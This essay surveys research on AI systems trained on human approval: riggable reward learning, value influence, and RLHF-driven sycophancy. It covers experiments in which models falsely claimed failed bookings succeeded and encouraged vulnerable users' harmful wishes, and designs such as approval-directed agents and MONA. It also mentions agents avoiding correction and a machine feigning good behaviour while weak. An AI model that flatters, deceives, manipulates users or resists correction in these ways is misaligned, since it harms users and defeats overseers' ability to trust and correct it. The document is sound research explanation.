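*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that a learning process should have. A learning process here uses the agent's past actions and observations to assign a probability to each reward function that might be the right one. One of the properties is being unriggable, which means that the agent's choice of actions doesn't change the result it should expect on average. Suppose the process takes every answer to the agent's questions at face value. Before asking a neutral question, the agent should expect to conclude X half the time, but before asking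 a fully leading one, it knows it will conclude X. The process is therefore riggable, because the choice of question changes the expected result.

A stricter requirement is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not choose. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where R is a reward function, h is the history of actions and observations, and the sum runs over every possible environment μ. The designer fixes P(R | μ) in advance, so the agent's actions can change only what it knows about its environment. Suppose the rater's earlier values are one of these facts. An answer that is always X then tells the system nothing and leaves X at 50%. The best it can do is serve X anyway, for an average of 5, so it prefers the neutral question and its average of 7.

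Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still have very bad results, as the last row of the table shows. If a printing error swaps the labels on the form, raters who hold X tick Y and vice versa. Each answer is still equally likely and the average score, judged by the answer given, is still 7, but everybody gets the wrong values. The system has no reason to correct the form, and it would choose swapped forms if they were slightly cheaper.

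Armstrong and colleagues give an example in which the agent gains much more from a swap. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays in a game of chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The two possible reward functions, one for a White win and one for a Black win, each still have a 50% chance of being chosen, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

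They also simulated an agent as a child asking its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. Becoming a banker earned 10 points, becoming a doctor earned 1, and each step across the grid subtracted 0.1. The agent treated the first answer it got as final. In one version, it knew in advance that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor". It still walked to its mother and back, and scored 9.5. Going straight to the reward for banking would have taken fewer steps whichever career was right, but only the mother's answer would make "banker" the final answer.

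In another version, both parents would have said "doctor", but the agent never asked them. Because the question still counted as open, the agent could take the money and credit itself with half of the banker's reward. It scored 4.9 by its own count and −0.1 by the standard its parents would have given it. Similarly, a city system that expected residents to reject an easy rule might gain by never holding the vote.

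Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An approval loop is such a process. To make a process uninfluenceable, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, and they could still settle it badly. For example, a process that found out what the residents wanted and then did the opposite would also be uninfluenceable.

A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, raises the further problem of an agent that is certain from the start that its reward is how much its teacher smiles. Its learning process is unriggable, because nothing it does will change that conclusion, but it still has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that makes her smile. Yudkowsky raised a very similar objection in 2003.

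### When values ought to change

Scoring the system by the values a rater held beforehand assumes it should serve those values, but people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Suppose a resident favours rule A (most years gained). The system shows her the objection about people with disabilities, and she thinks it over and changes her mind. It would be strange to penalise the system for no longer serving the view she has given up.

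In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem using a reward function that depends on a person's state of mind, including beliefs, emotions and preferences. The system's actions can change that state. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health might work better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be truly satisfied, but in a way that might have horrified her at the start.

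In another example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. The system scores −100 the first time it shows him one, but doing so turns him into a believer, and each theory he sees after that scores +100. Over three rounds, the system's total is +100. Most people would say Bob's original wishes should count. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. For instance, Bob might dread exercise until he takes it up. We cannot tell from the mathematics alone which story is right.

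Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

- If the system goes by how Bob feels at each moment, it will make him a believer.
- If it goes by his final judgment, it ignores his earlier objections completely. Carroll and colleagues see standard RLHF as similar to this, because people judge answers after reading them.
- If it goes by his initial values, it may lock them in. A Bob who started as a believer would remain one, even if he later had doubts.
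- If it goes by the values he would have developed without it, it gives up on helping him to improve on them, and may still influence him in harmful ways.
- If it considers only the immediate effect of each action, it can still use tricks that work at once, such as clickbait.
- If it goes by one state of mind that the designer considers correct, the designer has to know which one that is. Carroll and colleagues put coherent extrapolated volition in this group.
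- If it must leave the development of his values exactly as it would have been without it, doing nothing is the only permitted choice in most of their examples.
- If it may act only when every state of mind he could reach would prefer the result to inaction, or at least not mind, it again does nothing in Bob's case.

An assistant that goes by a person's initial values can also make that person miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that serves the original ambition persuades him to become a poet and then keeps him working as one.

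A ban on all influence would prevent manipulation, but it would also rule out honest argument. A person's state of mind includes beliefs, so even accurate survival figures would count as influence if they changed how a resident rated an allocation. The city could not tell residents about the disability objection if they had not already thought of it, so they would judge the allocation knowing less than the system did.

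If the city permits honest influence, it needs a way to recognise it. Kenton and colleagues' definition of manipulation helps, since an argument appeals to a person's reasoning instead of bypassing it. But a system could still mislead residents with true facts and sound arguments by choosing only those that favour whichever rule is easiest to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic. They observe that people generally manage to help each other in acceptable ways, even though nobody has a theory of how to treat a person whose wishes change. However, a friend usually influences only a few people, while a widely used AI system could influence most of the people who are supposed to judge it.

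### What the argument requires

These arguments do not show that every system trained on ratings will tamper with them. According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an incentive to cause an event if it can do so and the event would increase the reward it observes. They draw diagrams of what can affect what. These diagrams can prove that a design lacks an incentive to tamper but not that it has one, so they say only that a standard agent "may" have it.

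One requirement is that the system can reach the approval signal. A chatbot trained with ordinary RLHF cannot edit the database of ratings, but raters read its answers, so it can make a poor answer look good and may be able to change what a rater believes. An agent that can run programs on its developer's computers might be able to reach the database too.

The optimisation also has to be strong enough to find a way to use that reach. A model that tries many wordings will easily come across flattery, but finding a way to change a city's values over several months would take much more searching or planning. Everitt and colleagues wrote when most agents could not tamper with their rewards in any serious way, and they expected the problem to become more common as agents improved.

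Finally, training or planning has to favor the tampering. Training can do this even if the system has no plan to mislead anyone. If slightly flattering answers get higher ratings, reinforcement learning makes flattery more likely, as it would any other feature that raters liked. A planning system could work out a method of tampering it had never tried, provided its plans aim at a high signal.

The incentive to influence people also depends on how far ahead the system counts rewards. An agent that considers only the next two rounds gains nothing by turning Bob into a believer, because the −100 and the +100 cancel out. But a short horizon can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but loses users' trust later, so an agent has to count later rewards to have a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid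 clickbait. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

A system's good behaviour while it is weak is little evidence of whether it would tamper later. In Yudkowsky's account, the weak machine behaves well because pleasing its programmers is the only way it can get smiles. A commenter on *Magical Categories* thought it would behave well mainly to trick the programmers into trusting it, because a machine that valued the number of smiles would gain almost nothing from a few people compared with what it could produce later. This explanation requires a machine that already plans for a time when it has more power, while Yudkowsky's requires only that the machine hasn't yet found an easier way to get smiles.

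## What happens when models are trained on human approval

Companies have trained language models on human ratings for years, so researchers can now compare the theory of feedback tampering with how such models behave. The evidence bears on three claims that are easily confused. The first is that models please their raters, for instance by agreeing with them. The second is that models mislead their raters into approving answers they would reject if they knew the facts. The third and strongest is that models pursue approval as a goal of their own, and would look for new ways to get it if the old ones stopped working.

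To show that training makes a model please people, researchers need to find that agreeable answers get higher ratings and that training makes those answers more common. To show that a model misleads people, they also need to know something the raters don't, such as whether a flight was really booked. Showing that approval has become the model's own goal is much harder, because a model that only has a habit of flattery will behave the same way most of the time.

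### When training makes a model more agreeable

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on ratings makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In the idealised formula described earlier, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(kr), where *r* is the answer's reward and *k* is the training strength. Suppose a model endorses the false belief 20% of the time before training and corrects it otherwise, and every endorsement scores one point more than every correction. Agreement then rises to about 40% with *k* = 1 and 83% with *k* = 3. If corrections scored one point more instead, agreement would fall to about 8% with *k* = 1.

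In practice, both endorsing answers and corrections get a range of scores. Shapira and colleagues proved that training increases agreement on a question exactly when the average of e^(*kr*) is higher for the endorsing answers than for the corrections, where *r* is an answer's score and *k* is the strength of training. When training is weak, this amounts to comparing the two average scores, but when it is strong, the few highest-scoring answers matter most. Suppose a tenth of the endorsing answers are charming enough to score 4, the rest score −1, and every correction scores 0. The average endorsing answer then scores −0.5, so weak training (*k* = 0.2) slightly reduces agreement, from 20% to about 19%. Stronger training (*k* = 1) raises it to 59%, because it makes the charming answers much more probable. A developer who checked the model after a little training would wrongly conclude that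 the reward discouraged sycophancy.

The reward model learns any such bias from its raters. Only comparisons between an endorsing answer and a correction can teach it to favour one kind over the other, and the bias depends on the average strength of the raters' preference, measured in log-odds. Endorsing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still score lower on average. Suppose nine endorsing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and a tenth, which is absurdly fawning, loses to it 99% of the time. In log-odds, the one loss is larger than the nine wins combined, so the endorsing answers' average score is slightly below the correction's.

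Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. An earlier study led by Mrinank Sharma found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers accounted for its truthfulness and other qualities. Raters can reward a model for agreeing with a user who supports a policy and also for agreeing with one who opposes it, so this bias doesn't favour either side of a debate. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer.

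Researchers have measured how often existing reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a mistaken view from the user, such as a wrong answer the user believed but was unsure about. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. On the rest, the correcting answers scored higher, so training on those scores should make a model more truthful on those questions.

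These scores predicted behaviour. The researchers had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. When they chose from more answers, the chosen answers agreed with users more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. A version of the model trained with RLHF also agreed with users' mistakes more often than the version before RLHF.

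Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the simple example, where endorsing answers score one point more, a penalty of one point keeps agreement at 20%. They prove that the right penalty stops training from making the model more sycophantic and otherwise changes the result as little as possible. They have not trained a model this way, but Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in 2024 by applying a similar penalty when choosing the best of several answers.

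The penalty depends on a program detecting agreement, and a model might learn to agree in ways the program misses. Developers also need to know which beliefs are false, and they can seldom check this in ethics.

### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The rater is usually the person who asked the question, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after adding these ratings to the rewards it used in training. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

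The update combined several changes, including some to the model's memory and its access to recent information, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the clicks had probably added to the problem, because user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In some cases, the model's memory of a user also made the effect worse. Because the changes were released together, the episode does not show how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks.

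User approval also misled OpenAI when it decided to release the update. A small number of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it, and the results of the company's standard tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". The user trial was a poor check because it measured much the same thing that the training had rewarded, so a larger trial might only have made the company more confident.

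OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases, and that concerns about a model's behaviour can block a release even when user trials look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from a few days earlier, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change might discourage flattery that users soon tire of, but not flattery they continue to enjoy.

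### Choosing the version that voters like

A developer can also make a model more pleasing without training it on anyone's ratings, by building several versions and publishing the most popular one. Companies have done this on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), which ranks language models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and submit only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes.

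Some of that gain is luck. Each version gets a limited number of votes, so even identical models end up with different scores. If ten versions' scores vary around the same average with a standard deviation of 65 points, the highest will be about 100 points above that average. The researchers confirmed on the real site that a developer can gain by submitting several identical or nearly identical versions.

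When the versions really differ, choosing the top scorer also favours whatever voters like, which might be accuracy, a friendly tone or flattery. This has the same effect as keeping the highest-reward answer out of several, except that the developer is choosing a whole model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* shows that companies used public votes to decide which version to present, but it does not show that the chosen versions were more sycophantic.

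### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on approval can produce lies and manipulation as well as flattery. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and predicted how each user would rate the replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model to imitate conversations with especially high ratings and avoid those with especially low ones. They repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

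The experiment used about 128,000 starting situations in four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What the model learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, which the booking tool fails to buy | Claim that the booking succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
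| Advice | Uncertainty about trying something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that the user was more likely to try it |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before this training, the model's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The researchers had not told the model to deceive anyone.

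The booking setting gives the clearest evidence of deception. The simulated user cannot see that the booking tool has returned an error, and tends to give a bad rating when told about it. If the model falsely reports success, it gets a good rating, at least until the user discovers there is no booking. The city's system does much the same if it leaves patients' deaths out of its monthly report. In the advice setting, the model also changed what users did. Those who tried the harmful activity enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the training favoured answers that nudged users towards it.

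In this first version of the experiment, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Real therapy clients differ, and many would rate a hard truth more highly, so the researchers repeated the therapy setting with a mixture of users. Those whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot rated harmful encouragement highly, while the others rated it poorly.

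Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them. It encouraged their harmful wishes and gave everyone else suitable advice, because this gets the highest ratings from both groups. The descriptions did not have to mention gullibility, because the model could learn to tell the groups apart by other differences. Someone who read a hundred random conversations would find about two with vulnerable users, and could easily conclude that the model was safe.

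Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harmful behaviour. They mixed examples from ordinary safety training into each round, up to 75% of the data, but this did little to reduce the behaviour. They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to find harmful conversations and keep them out of the thumbs-up examples. Filtering often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best.

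In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the model learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This is harder to detect, because a helpful travel agent might ask the same question. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed much of the plainly harmful material, but the model still became harmful after training on borderline conversations that the filter let through.

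It is uncertain how far these results apply to commercial chatbots. The raters were language models, and the researchers had prompted some of them to reward harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues describe the advice setting as unrealistic. The trained models were small by commercial standards, although the same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. The experiment also provides little evidence about slow manipulation, because the main conversations lasted only one or two turns and training became unstable in longer ones. It shows that models can learn through training to identify and exploit users who reward harmful answers, but it did not measure how many real people would reward such answers.

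Some evidence comes from real people. According to Williams and colleagues, another 2024 study, by Wen and colleagues, found that RLHF can lead models to mislead human raters into giving incorrect feedback on factual and coding questions. Those raters were not the model's own users. A model usually has no information about the person paid to rate its answers, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. It has much more information about a user, who may have spent an hour describing her problems before giving feedback.

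### Ratings in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar patterns in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, they used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential," which a conversation has if it could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's value judgments with the chatbot's, or lead the user to act against their own values.

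Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs (0.076%), 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each type. In some of the severe cases, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that government agencies were watching them or that they were prophets. In others, it wrote every message that someone sent to a romantic partner. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day that could severely distort someone's beliefs. They could see only single conversations, so they usually couldn't tell whether any harm followed.

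To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers classified another set of more than 500,000 that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them overall. The thumbs-up rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three types.

The proportion of thumbs-up ratings was below average in conversations with signs that users had taken on Claude's value judgments or acted against their own values. Those signs often included regret, so the lower ratings are not surprising. But when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, the proportion was above average. People who believe something false usually don't know it is false, so they have no reason to rate the chatbot lower for it.

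These results are correlations, so they do not show that users liked the conversations because of the disempowerment potential. Someone who wants reassurance may be easier to please than someone who wants working software. The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, which makes that explanation less likely. However, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

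Changes over time might account for part of the difference too. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and conversations with disempowerment potential also became more common. These conversations therefore come disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall, which could raise their thumbs-up share by up to about four percentage points even if users had no preference for them.

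If users do prefer disempowering answers, a company that trains its models on user ratings could pass that preference on to them. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They invented 360 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. The share of disempowering answers it picked hardly changed when it had more answers to choose from. The reward model neither strongly rewarded disempowering answers, as raw user feedback might, nor reliably discouraged them.

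Some of the answers counted as disempowering seem harmless. In one example, an overwhelmed user who had not eaten by 1 p.m. asked the chatbot to decide what to do next. The reward model scored an answer that told the user to stop work and eat higher than one that gave the same advice but asked which option felt more doable. A user who asks for a decision could reasonably prefer the first answer.

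Some users also want affirmation for understandable reasons. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a study of Reddit discussions about ChatGPT, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) found that people facing trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation for emotional support. The researchers argue that designers should weigh these benefits against the risks instead of trying to remove all sycophancy. A thumbs-up from such a user may reflect real comfort, but it does not show whether the comfort helped the user in the long run.

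### Whether newer models are less sycophantic

Sycophancy seems to have declined since the GPT-4o episode, but the public evidence is thin. Anthropic says it has become less common from one generation of Claude to the next but has not disappeared. Its summary of the Claude study gives no figures for the decline. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o, as significantly less sycophantic. It cites Spiral-Bench, a test of whether chatbots reinforce delusions, but gives no scores.

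Some users still found ChatGPT too agreeable in the second half of 2025, the period that Noshin and colleagues studied. One said that GPT-5 agreed with everything and gave illness statistics that added to the user's health anxiety. Others tested ChatGPT by proposing bad business ideas, which it praised. The researchers collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments by searching for words related to sycophancy, so their sample shows what users complained about, not how often chatbots flatter people.

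Even a good test score is only limited reassurance. Williams and colleagues tested their models for sycophancy and toxicity with standard tests before and after the harmful training. The scores often did not change, and they did not change at all when only 2% of the simulated therapy users had been vulnerable. Adding ordinary safety data improved the scores, but the model still encouraged vulnerable users' harmful wishes. The tests probably lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. A better test would use conversations like those in the model's training, but usually only the developer has those.

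### Whether approval becomes the model's own goal

When the filter stopped the booking model from lying, the model began talking users out of their trips. The training process can explain this change without the model having a goal of winning approval, even though it seems to have found another way to pursue one. The filter removed the lies from the thumbs-up examples, and among the remaining conversations, those in which the model discouraged the trip got good ratings. Further training therefore made that behaviour more common.

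Williams and colleagues looked for signs of intent by having a model write out its reasoning before it replied. They had trained it in the therapy setting with 10% vulnerable users. They showed it the same person twice, once with a vulnerable user's traits and once without. When it encouraged the vulnerable version to do something harmful, in its reasoning it almost always justified this as being for the user's own good. Quite often the reasoning also included a plan to manipulate or deceive the user, supposedly for the user's benefit. Openly harmful motives were rare.

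Williams and colleagues compare the model's written justifications to motivated reasoning in people, who can find elaborate reasons for what they already want to do. The model did not write out its reasoning during training, so training did not directly reward these justifications. If the reasoning shows how the model chose its replies, it is evidence that the model intended to manipulate users. But other studies have found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, so the researchers draw no firm conclusion.

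The harmful behaviour also spread beyond the situations in which the model had learned it, often from one of the four settings to another. This suggests that the model had learned something more general than a set of stock replies. It might have learned to pursue approval as a goal, but a general habit of telling people what they want to hear would have produced the same spread.

None of these models altered the record of its ratings. Williams and colleagues mention one study by Denison and colleagues (2024) in which models did progress from sycophancy to tampering with their own reward. This happened very rarely, and the researchers had trained the models on a carefully designed sequence of tasks.

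A more telling experiment would change what earns approval after training. Researchers could tell a model that has learned to flatter that its next raters dislike compliments but give high marks to confident wrong answers. A model that pursued approval for its own sake would drop the compliments and start giving confident wrong answers, while a model with only a habit of flattery would have no reason to start giving wrong answers.

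## Designs meant to remove the incentive to manipulate raters

Filtering out harmful conversations did not reliably stop models from learning to manipulate simulated users. Some researchers have instead looked for ways to use people's judgments without giving a system an incentive to manipulate those people.

### Christiano's approval-directed agent

Paul Christiano proposed one such design in 2014. His essay, hosted on Arbital, imagines a human overseer called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

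Hugh's ratings are normally hypothetical. Arthur might estimate how Hugh would rate an action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to consider it. Hugh can therefore oversee many agents at once, and the hypothetical Hugh can have assistants, powerful computers and more time than a real decision would allow. He can also rate very small steps. If Arthur plays chess, Hugh might rate its choices about which lines of play to examine, and billions of such choices could produce much better chess than Hugh can play.

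If Hugh rated only the moves, Arthur would play the ones Hugh thought were good, whether or not they were. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits the result. Christiano therefore proposes starting with a simple agent and a simple overseer and improving them together. Arthur could advise Hugh on his ratings, for example, or oversee its own more powerful successor.

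Christiano expects mistakes in this design to do less harm than mistakes in an AI's goals. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because people who found it would stop the AI from reaching the goal. If Hugh, the overseer, felt apathetic and rated actions superficially, Arthur, the AI, would act half-heartedly, and Hugh would soon notice. Christiano thinks a simple misunderstanding of what Hugh approves of would make Arthur inert rather than hostile. This is plausible for errors that make the ratings vague or random, but less reassuring for consistent errors, because the AI would take a harmful action if its overseer always rated that action highly.

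Christiano had three main concerns:

- Arthur might be less useful than an AI that pursues goals, unless its overseer was extremely capable.
- Examples of Hugh's ratings might not be enough to define his approval, if Arthur did not already share his concepts.
- An intelligent agent of this kind might need parts that pursue goals. Arthur might run a calculation, for instance, because it helps to predict Hugh's ratings.

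He was cautiously optimistic about the first two and thought the third was probably the most important. He suggested solving it by having Hugh's hypothetical approval choose the calculations too, down to routines so simple that nobody needs to oversee them. He also worried that very long reflection might change the overseer, who could stop caring about the real world or decide that he was living in a simulation. A few hours at a desk under normal conditions seemed safer to him.

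### The bridge example

How Hugh gives his ratings also matters. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge or take a detour that is a few minutes longer. He thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour has 0.01, so Arthur crosses despite the 1% chance of disaster.

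These ratings record which action is best but not how much worse the others are. Hugh could instead rate each action by how good its outcome would be. If a safe crossing earns 1 and a collapse earns 0, the expected rating for crossing is still 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour only if Hugh would rate it above 0.99. If Hugh thinks a collapse is a thousand times as bad as the delay, he should give the detour 0.999. But if he gave it 0.9 because it was safe but a little slow, Arthur would drive across the bridge.

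Hugh could also rate the decision by what Arthur knew at the time, giving a high rating for crossing only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. This requires Hugh to understand what Arthur was thinking. Christiano's essay recommends using both methods. Polls that only ask residents to pick the better of two allocations have the same weakness as Hugh's original ratings. A system that maximised its chance of winning such a comparison would accept a small risk of disaster for a trivial improvement.

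### Present and future approval

*Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) explains why an approval-directed agent might have no reason to manipulate its overseer. It starts with an agent that can raise its score by editing the formula that computes it. Designers can prevent this by having the agent judge every plan with its current formula, which gives no credit for a higher score under an edited one. Demski calls this problem the easy problem of wireheading, a term for stimulating one's own reward directly.

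In the hard problem, the score comes from a person. An agent that maximises a person's future evaluation can gain by deceiving or brainwashing her. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, restates Demski's solution as using the person's present evaluation to judge plans. Someone who has not been brainwashed will usually give a very low rating to a plan to brainwash her. (IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's proposed way of building such agents, which Byrnes doubts would work well.)

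In the city, 70 of the hundred residents approve of the current allocation. Suppose that adding the line about decent people to the hospital's appointment reminders would raise this to 80 by next year, but only 15 residents would approve today of a plan to change their views this way. A system that maximises next year's approval compares 80 with 70 and adds the line, while one that goes by present approval compares 15 with 70 and doesn't. This works only if the residents judge the whole plan, including its effect on them, because nearly everyone would say yes if asked only whether the hospital should send reminders.

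Judging plans by a present standard can also make an agent protect that standard from correction. In Everitt and colleagues' grid world, the reward function mistakenly favours rocks over diamonds until the agent visits its user, who corrects it. An agent that judges plans by its current function, and foresees that a corrected one would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as if its current function would govern all its later choices, even though that is false, has no reason to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds. An approval-directed agent would accept correction if its overseer currently approved of being able to correct it, as most people probably would.

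Byrnes thinks human pride works in a similar way. He imagines Alex, who is proud of being honest because he greatly admires someone who values honesty. Alex would love this person's approval, and could perhaps win it later by tricking them into thinking he is honest. But while planning the trick, Alex imagines the person being appalled by it, so he is unlikely to go through with it.

Byrnes argues that intelligent beings can be motivated by approval without trying to manipulate the people whose approval they value. A commenter suggested that Alex, who admires Hugh, might be honest only because Hugh would turn against him if he discovered a deception. Byrnes thinks some people act on their self-image even when confident that nobody will know. He accepts that other motives can outweigh pride, and he does not offer a plan for building an AI that works this way.

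### Problems with relying on the present evaluator

Byrnes points out that a real person could not inspect all of an AI's plans. People consider several plans a second, or millions a year, and a powerful AI would consider far more. The AI therefore needs a learned copy of the person's judgment, and the copy can be wrong. Alex has the same problem, because the man he imagines may not care as much about honesty as Alex believes. A commenter on Byrnes's post asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good.

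Hugh can correct the copy by checking some decisions himself. Christiano recommends that in high-stakes situations Hugh sometimes make Arthur consult him even when Arthur knows what Hugh wants, so that Arthur will also ask when it is wrong about what Hugh wants. These checks help with errors that turn up in ordinary decisions, but they may miss an error that matters only in a rare situation, or one that Hugh makes too.

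The evaluator also cannot judge a plan it does not understand. Byrnes imagines an AI trying to invent advanced nanotechnology that considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". A copy of its present supervisor would not understand this. The AI will be less useful than one that can plan freely if the copy rejects everything unfamiliar, but the copy provides little protection if it approves plans on trust. Christiano would give the overseer more time and better assistants. Another commenter suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that a simulated person could follow, though an explanation that satisfies a layperson might still leave out the dangerous part.

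Arthur may also learn to predict the wrong thing. Demski considers a system that learns from human-labelled examples what counts as building a bridge. The rule "whatever people labelled as bridge-building" will always fit those labels at least as well as the intended rule. Adding more examples does not fix this, because people have to label those too. Similarly, if Arthur is trained on Hugh's ratings, it could learn to predict the number in the database instead of Hugh's opinion. The two are normally identical, but if someone can change the database, Arthur may predict a high rating for an action that leads to a forged entry. Christiano was aware that people other than Hugh might enter ratings, and said he would not use a version that learned only from examples where the stakes were high.

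Demski suggests asking people about imaginary cases in which the two rules disagree. The city could describe a month in which the system forged every form to show full approval, and ask residents what they think of it. An agent that predicts the database would expect a perfect score, while the residents would presumably condemn the forgery. To find the right cases, people need to understand what the system has learned, and Demski considers explaining this to them a large problem of its own.

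Arbital's *In defense of maximization*, another essay by Christiano, discusses the objection that Arthur is still maximising approval even with a good copy of Hugh. People use approval as a stand-in for good consequences, and the two are most likely to differ at the extremes. The action with the highest possible rating might be one that Hugh badly misunderstands, or one whose description includes an irresistible argument. In the worst case, opening the description could let the system take over Hugh's computer.

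Christiano gives four replies. Hugh rates actions rather than all their possible consequences, which leaves less room for perverse solutions. Other AI systems of similar ability can point out misunderstandings and argue against a proposal. Weaker systems can look for faults in the rating process beforehand, which matters most for faults that would do permanent damage the first time they occurred. Finally, Hugh can disapprove of the internal steps Arthur would use to search for ways to exploit him.

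These replies reduce the danger, but the second and third depend on helpers that Hugh can trust, and the last depends on an agent whose internal steps also follow Hugh's approval. How to build such an agent was Christiano's most important open question. Christiano could not think of a credible scenario in which maximising approval would be especially harmful, though he said he would feel more comfortable with a system that did not use its ingenuity to exploit its users.

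### Approval for each step

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned part of Christiano's idea into a training method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to high rewards later, so it can teach a system to take early steps that help it fool its raters later. MONA gives each action credit only for its own score, *r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ, where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's judgment of how much the action will help later on. The overseer makes this judgment without seeing what the action leads to.

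Under MONA, the city's system would get credit in January for adding appointment reminders only if the overseer thought then that adding them was a good idea. That credit would not include the extra approval the reminders might bring in June. Farquhar and colleagues proved that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval.

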